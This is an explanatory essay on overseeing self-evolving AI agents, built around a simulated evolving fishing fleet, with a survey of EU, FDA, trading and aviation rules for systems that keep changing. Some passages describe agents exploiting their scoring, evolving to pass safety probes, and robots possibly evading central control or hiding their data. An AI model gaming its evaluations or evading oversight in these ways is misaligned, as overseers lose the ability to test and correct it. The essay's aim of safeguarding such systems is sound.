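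The experiments fit the theory, but they do not test whether isolation causes safety to decline, because they included no comparison system with outside correction. Wang and colleagues ran two isolated systems of small language models for 20 rounds. In the system that learned by reinforcement learning, the harmfulness of answers to hostile prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the system that learned through memory, harmfulness rose more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. The examples from Moltbook, such as agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism, are selected conversations and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

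In their October survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the trilemma as a design constraint, not a universal law. Designers should state which useful changes remain possible, who oversees them, and how much blocking the risky ones reduces performance. They also find that nobody has established how common harmful drift is when there is no attacker. SEABench had no attacker, but it searched for failures, so it cannot show how common such drift is. Chen and colleagues propose letting agents evolve on ordinary successes and failures while the safety tests stay fixed, and they acknowledge that there may be no drift.

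### Keeping watch on a changing fleet

Before the boats sail, the ministry can set aside probes, simulated situations whose results never affect which rules the algorithm copies. Chen and colleagues would use them to measure drift:

drift at time t = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

Here b(A₀) is the list of decisions that the original system makes on the probes, b(Aₜ) is the current system's list, and d is a measure of distance chosen in advance. If 4 of 100 decisions differ, the drift might be 4%. The four changes may be improvements, so somebody has to look at them.

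Probes take computing time but leave the fleet free to adapt, as long as nobody acts on the results. If the ministry deletes every rule that fails a probe, the probes become part of selection, and the fleet may evolve to pass them, as Ofria's organisms did. A failed probe should therefore lead to tests in new situations, and the ministry should base its decision on those tests. This weakens the selection but doesn't remove it, because the probes still influence which rules are tested further.

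While the fleet evolves, the program should record the rules it rejects as well as those it keeps. If no legal bank rule spreads after the fish move, the record can show why. If none ever appeared, the designer needs more variety. If several appeared and lost to poachers, the designer needs a different score. Chen and colleagues also distinguish between safe options that a system discarded and those it never had. They recommend recording which version of the evaluator was used, since a better score may only mean that the scoring has changed.

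A lineage record adds each boat's parents and mutations. When an inspector finds one poacher, the record shows where its rule arose and which other boats inherited it, including boats that have not yet reached the reef. Lin and colleagues recommend recording every mutation, selection and reproduction in this way. Neither record slows adaptation, but both are less complete for language-model agents, whose summaries can obscure where a lesson came from.

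Limits on change between tests have drawbacks. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) restricts how far evolution may alter the internal circuit that a model uses for safety. A similar limit on the boats' strings, such as letting only one digit change between tests, would work badly because it would allow 10111 to become the reef rule 11111 but forbid the direct step to the bank, which needs two flips.

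It would be better to limit the boats' behaviour than to limit how many of them may change their rules. Suppose that at most two boats may change their rules between tests, which take place once a season. If both go to the reef, they can make 14 hauls there before the next test. The cap limits the damage, but these hauls still break the closed-area standard. When the fish move to the bank, twenty boats need ten seasons to follow. The boats still waiting lose 7 tonnes each per season, a total of (18 + 16 + … + 2) × 7 = 630 tonnes over the ten seasons.

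The ministry could also demand stronger evidence before it accepts a change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that cautious acceptance made harmful updates to agents less frequent. But the tests used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, and caution did not improve that. Such a system is safer mainly because it changes less, so it will probably also miss useful changes. The paper recommends independent tests that cover both the behaviour an update is meant to change and the behaviour it should preserve.

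### When to test again and how to go back

A fixed timetable can miss sudden changes, such as the refund agent's collapse or the spread of a reef rule. Testing every generation would detect them early but take a lot of resources. Certain events should therefore prompt tests beyond those scheduled or required by law. These include a move by the fish, an unusually large catch, a shrinking safety margin, or a Price equation result suggesting that violators are leaving more copies. An unusually high reward also deserves attention because it may come from an exploit, as the refund agent's rating did.

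There is no accepted schedule for retesting. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes measuring how often updates make a robot less safe, along with how fast it adapts and how much it forgets, but reports that the field has no standard evaluation under continuous drift. Retesting is also most disruptive when it is most useful, because if the ministry stops evolution for every test, the fleet can't adapt just after the fish have moved.

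If a test fails, the ministry can return to an earlier version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that 79.6% of such attempts succeeded in experiments with embodied agents when conditions drifted after an upgrade. Unsafe behaviour then stayed low, but performance on the task recovered only partly. Since about one attempt in five failed, a fleet also needs a simpler fallback, such as an order to return to port.

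Restoring a system's earlier rules does not restore the conditions in which they were tested. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines software agents whose effects on the outside world remain after the agents return to an earlier state. In the fishery, restoring the rules from season 49 does not bring back any fish. If the stock has fallen from 1,000 tonnes to 400, the earlier test result no longer applies, because those runs started with 1,000. Under the old deep-water rule, each boat also lands 14 tonnes a season instead of the 21 now available at the bank, so the twenty boats together land 140 tonnes less.

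The problem may also return. If the score still rewards reef fish and mutation can still produce the reef rule, the restored fleet has the same 86% chance as before of producing a poacher within ten generations. A clean result immediately after the repair shows only that the old version is back, so Chen and colleagues recommend that testers let adaptation resume and then repeat the fixed probes.

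### Who controls the copying?

A more direct safeguard is to control reproduction. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers physical robots whose bodies evolve as well as their software. A robot's digital description mutates or combines with another robot's, and machines then print and assemble the offspring. The paper proposes restricting reproduction to one or a few central facilities. Operators could then count the robots, limit how many are made each day, test each new one before release, and stop evolution with a "kill switch" that shuts down production.

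Researchers already build robot groups that adapt without outside oversight. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) reviews systems in which robots exchange and replace their digital descriptions among themselves, usually at different times. Such a group can adapt without contact with a base, but an inspector has no single point at which to examine every new rule.

Under central control, the fishery's boats would accept new rules only from the ministry's computer, which would test each one first. This could prevent boats from using any known reef rule, but it would also slow the search. A direct switch from the deep water to the bank occurs in about one copy in 10,000. If the ministry can test four copies a day, the average wait is 2,500 days, or almost seven years. Screening the strings automatically would be much faster for a fault as simple as area code 11, but not for one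 that appears only when the whole fleet is at sea, such as overfishing by twenty boats that all follow the legal rule 10111.

Eiben and colleagues do not think central control is enough. Robots might evolve ways around it, since a robot that escapes a restriction may leave more offspring. They think robots are very unlikely to reproduce outside the facility and more likely to stop sharing their data. Their remedy is a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also discuss giving robots built-in values, such as no wish to reproduce independently, but those values could change too, so the facility would have to check them in every new robot.

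They foresee evolving robots being used in mines, in nuclear power plants and on other planets, where people cannot easily go and robots may have to adapt on the spot. A central facility is hardest to use in such places. A robot on another planet would have to wait for its replacement to arrive, or the facility would have to be there too, perhaps with nobody nearby to inspect the robots it makes.

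Controlling reproduction also does not cover changes that happen between one copy and the next. The refund agent had no offspring but changed by writing to its own memory, so a facility that tested only new agents would never have examined it again. For agents of that kind, the equivalent is to control who may approve lasting changes to their memory, tools or instructions. If a person must approve each change, the speed at which that person can review changes limits how fast the agent can learn.

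## What do existing laws and standards ask of systems that keep changing?

Regulators of medical software, trading algorithms and aircraft have to decide how far a system may change after they approve it. The European Union (EU) also has a general law, the AI Act, with provisions for systems that keep learning. A ministry could borrow from each of these rules, although none was written for simulated fishing boats that evolve.

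### Is a genetic algorithm an AI system?

The AI Act applies only to AI systems. Its definition, in force since February 2025, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Adaptiveness means that a system's behaviour changes through self-learning while it is in use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Both a frozen rule and a fleet that is still adapting can therefore be AI systems.

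It is harder to say whether an evolved rule involves inference. The definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission does not mention genetic algorithms, and its guidelines support both answers. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, but exclude "classical heuristics", including trial-and-error methods that follow predefined steps rather than learn from data. A genetic algorithm is a search method that works by trial and error and follows predefined steps.

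The answer probably depends on how the designer uses the algorithm. Calvez and Hutzler used one to set two numbers in a model of ants. This resembles one of the Commission's examples of a system outside the definition, in which machine learning estimates parameters for an established physics model. Evolving the boats' rules is more like reinforcement learning, which the Commission includes and describes as refining a strategy by trial and error. Even a rule as short as 10111 was evolved, not written by a person. Freezing the rules afterwards would not take them outside the definition, because a system can qualify even if it meets some parts of the definition only while it is being built.

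A court might disagree, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. When the Commission first published them in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the guidelines exclude, meets the Act's definition.

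Even if the fleet's software is an AI system, the Act may require little of it. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products or serve listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. Software that directs fishing boats probably fits neither description. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, a system that only optimises performance has no safety function. A ministry could still use the high-risk rules as a model for its own.

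### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

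Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes. If the fishery's assessment had covered both the bank and the deep water, the boats could switch between them without a new assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of permitted changes must be. A provider therefore has a reason to describe them as broadly as possible in the first assessment, to avoid later ones. For most of the listed purposes, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body.

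Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose the fishery's software estimates the yield of each area from the fleet's own catches. If one poor season drives every boat out of the deep water, there will be no new catches to correct the estimate, and the boats will stay away even after the fish return. Sending one boat there each season would break the loop. If that boat makes three hauls and lands 2 tonnes per haul instead of 3, the fleet's catch that season will be 3 tonnes smaller.

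No provider has to follow these high-risk rules yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. No one has yet seen how broadly providers will describe future changes or whether authorities will object. The amendment also changed parts of Article 43, so providers should check the latest wording before relying on the exception.

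### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

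The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making and testing it, with criteria it must meet;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan should state whether software will make the changes automatically, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting what the software may alter. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data. If it reuses the test data, it must also explain how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them.

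In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained monitor must give significantly fewer, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) may not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device. Comparing it with the original rather than the previous version stops small losses from adding up over many updates. If it passes, the manufacturer can install the update. But if the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, even though the device has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

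Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. But Fibresolve is a locked device that its makers retrain and test before release. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and devices on the market are generally locked. Experience with these plans therefore provides little evidence about devices that adapt on their own.

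*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices in the EU. Because of the cost of a new assessment, many manufacturers there now sell devices that do not change. According to the paper, the main weakness of such plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

### Trading algorithms and aircraft

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, combines tests of trading algorithms with close supervision during use. An investment firm must test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update. The tests should ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm also sets limits for the launch, such as a maximum number of orders.

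The firm must review its systems once a year and test them with twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

These rules apply to evolved algorithms as well as handwritten ones, but evolution makes it harder to decide when to test again. Each round of evolution may replace only a few of an algorithm's trading rules, so it is unclear which round counts as a substantial update. Such small changes made prices turbulent in Arthur and colleagues' simulated stock market. A firm's tests also cannot reproduce how its competitors' algorithms will adapt to its own. The kill function limits the damage when the tests miss something, but it does not reverse completed trades.

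The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, so it offers no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, and measures how well the model handles new data. Retraining is a change to the approved design, and a major change needs a new approval.

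| Rules | Set in advance | Measured | When to assess or test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Permitted changes | Compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness | An unplanned change affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| FDA change control plans | Each change, its tests and its risks | Performance on separate test data | A significant change falls outside the plan or does not follow it |
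| EU trading rules | Test methods, launch limits and a kill function | Behaviour in tests, under stress and in live trading | Before a substantial update, and in a yearly review |
| EASA concept paper | Operating conditions and training data | Performance on new data | The applicant retrains the model |

All four sets of rules mainly treat systems one at a time, which can miss problems that arise between them. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with several AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm. The first supplier updates its system within an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second supplier set its alarm thresholds for the old estimates, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody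 has changed it. The risk to patients may therefore increase without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

CERRE also doubts that the Act's rules on intended purpose suit systems that act autonomously, because the rules assume that somebody chooses a new purpose. An autonomous agent may start doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen it, which leaves it unclear who is responsible. An evolving fleet raises the same problem, since nobody decided that the boats should poach.

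### Work on measurement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is working on how to test AI systems, sought advice in January 2026 on measuring and improving the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* lists "specification gaming", another name for exploits, as a risk. It also asks how updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software, how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, and how to manage agents that interact with one another.

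A ministry with evolving boats would want answers to all of these questions, but the request imposes no requirements. It also covers only security, and it defines an agent system as containing at least one generative AI model, which would exclude the fishery's boats with their five-digit rules.

NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then state whether the benchmark measures this directly or only measures something related, and report the uncertainty in the scores. The draft concerns language models, but this advice would suit the fishery too. For example, the number of reef hauls directly measures compliance with the closure but is only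 indirect evidence about the fish stock inside the reef.

According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are stable over time. This seriously limits their use for testing a system that is still adapting. A fixed benchmark can show whether the boats still behave as they did in the original conditions, but not how they behave in conditions that arose later.

A technical standard can fail to achieve its purpose. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a report in which Julia Lane, a NIST associate, found that organisations often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure whether anyone adopts them or whether they work. She proposes a "theory of change", which sets out in advance how a standard should lead to its intended result, so people can measure each step and correct what fails.

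For the closed-area standard, the steps might be that skippers install position recorders, hauls on the reef decline, and the fish there recover. If 19 of the 20 boats install recorders and reef hauls fall to zero, but the fish do not recover, the standard has failed at the last step. The boats may be fishing just outside the boundary, or the reef may have a problem unrelated to fishing. The ministry would need to find out which before tightening the rule. Lane proposes this way of evaluating standards but reports no trial of it in the article.

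### Describing the model

All these assessments depend on knowing what the system does. The most widely used format for describing agent-based models is the ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") protocol, which Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006 and updated for the second time in 2020. It has seven parts: the model's purpose and the patterns used to judge it, its agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data, and a full description of each component.

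The design concepts are the most useful part for describing evolving agents. They include adaptation, objectives, learning, interaction, chance and emergence, which means results that arise from the agents' behaviour instead of being written into the program. In the fishery, the modeller would have to state that boats copy one another's rules in proportion to their catch, and specify whether fish from the reef count towards that catch. A reader could then notice, before anyone runs the model, that the score rewards poaching.

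Documentation helps only if somebody checks it. LeBaron and colleagues published the artificial stock market's mutation probabilities, but the error in them remained until Ehrentreich did the calculation. An ODD description covers how rules evolve but not which rules will result, so a regulator would also need the evolved rules and a record of the exact program version and settings. The protocol sets no limits on behaviour, so even a model of a fleet that poaches constantly can follow it fully.

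### A change plan for the fishery

The FDA's format is the easiest to adapt to the fishery because it specifies most clearly what to write down. A plan for a fleet that evolves at sea might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Fishery |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Each boat may choose any of the three open areas and make up to three hauls a season |
| Timing | Automatic, between seasons |
| Assumed conditions | No open area yields more than 3 tonnes per haul, and the stock regrows by 200 tonnes in an average season |
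| Test before use | Simulated runs of the whole fleet, without a collapse |
| If the fleet fails | It keeps its previous rules if they pass the same test, and otherwise stays in port |
| New assessment | Conditions differ from those assumed, or somebody changes the score, the mutation step or the boats' sensors |

The limit on hauls has to account for the whole fleet, because boats that each follow the plan could still empty the fishing ground together, just as the hospital's systems could each comply and still endanger patients. A limit of three hauls per boat keeps the fleet's catch to at most 180 tonnes a season.

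When the fish move to the bank, the boats can follow them without a new assessment. If all twenty boats stayed in the deep water, their catch would fall from 180 tonnes to 120, and moving to the bank would restore it to 180. But if the bank began to yield 4 tonnes per haul, the fleet would catch 240 tonnes, and the ministry would have to reassess the plan even if no boat had changed its rule.

The ministry can't test every permitted fleet in advance. A rule combines one of three areas with zero to three hauls, which gives 12 possible rules, and twenty boats using those rules can form about 85 million different fleets. The ministry can prove that none of these fleets will take more than 180 tonnes in the assumed conditions, but to find out how often bad seasons would cause a collapse, it has to test each new fleet before use.

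A system that is retested after every change needs more runs per test than one that is approved once. A fleet that only just breaks the stock standard has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs without a collapse. If evolution produced such a fleet every season for 50 seasons, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. To reduce this to about 5%, each test would have to require 688 runs without a collapse. But this stricter test would also block many safe changes, because a fleet that collapses in only 0.1% of runs, well within the standard, would fail it half the time.

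### Freeze, approve a range, or supervise outcomes

A ministry that freezes the boats' rules knows exactly which rules are in use, and its tests apply to those rules. Freezing suits aircraft, where a single failure can kill hundreds of people. It also makes accidents easier to investigate, because the rule that caused the accident still exists afterwards.

The disadvantage of freezing the rules is that the world still changes. After the fish move, a frozen fleet making three hauls per boat in the deep water catches 60 tonnes less a season than one that moves to the bank. Freezing can also become unsafe. Suppose the fish stay in the deep water but warmer seas reduce regrowth to 150 tonnes a season. A fleet that takes 180 tonnes a season then shrinks the stock by 30 tonnes a season, from 1,000 tonnes to 70 after 31 seasons. A frozen model in medical software can likewise become less accurate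 as patients and clinical practice change.

Approving a range of change lets the boats follow the fish while keeping them within limits the ministry has examined. It also gives the designer a reason to say in advance what might change and how to test it. But the ministry has to anticipate the changes that matter. The fishery's plan permits fishing in any open area, which includes the water just outside the reef because nobody thought to exclude that water. A narrow range leads to frequent reassessments, while a wide one includes many combinations of changes nobody has examined. The designer usually knows more about the system than the ministry does, and benefits from a wide range.

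The ministry could instead let the rules change freely and supervise the results, so that it would not need to predict how the boats might adapt. If edge fishing reduced the stock inside the reef, a fish survey could reveal it even though no boat had broken a rule. The FDA is considering a step in this direction for medical devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August 2026 (FDA, 2026), the agency asks whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

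Supervision allows some harm before anyone can respond, so it works best when problems appear quickly and somebody can stop the system at once, as in trading. Slow decline is harder to detect. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. Supervision is also poorly suited to rare failures. The ministry cannot judge the stock standard by waiting for collapses, because a real fishing ground provides only one run at a time. It would need 299 separate grounds without a collapse to show what 299 simulated runs can show.

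The ministry could combine supervision with an approved range. Under the plan, the fleet can take at most 180 tonnes in a season. If the boats may sail only when the stock is at least 280 tonnes, at least 100 will remain even if no fish regrow that season, so fishing alone cannot cause a collapse. This holds whichever permitted rules evolve, provided the survey doesn't overestimate the stock. If the ministry estimates 280 tonnes when there are 240, the fleet can reduce the stock to 60.
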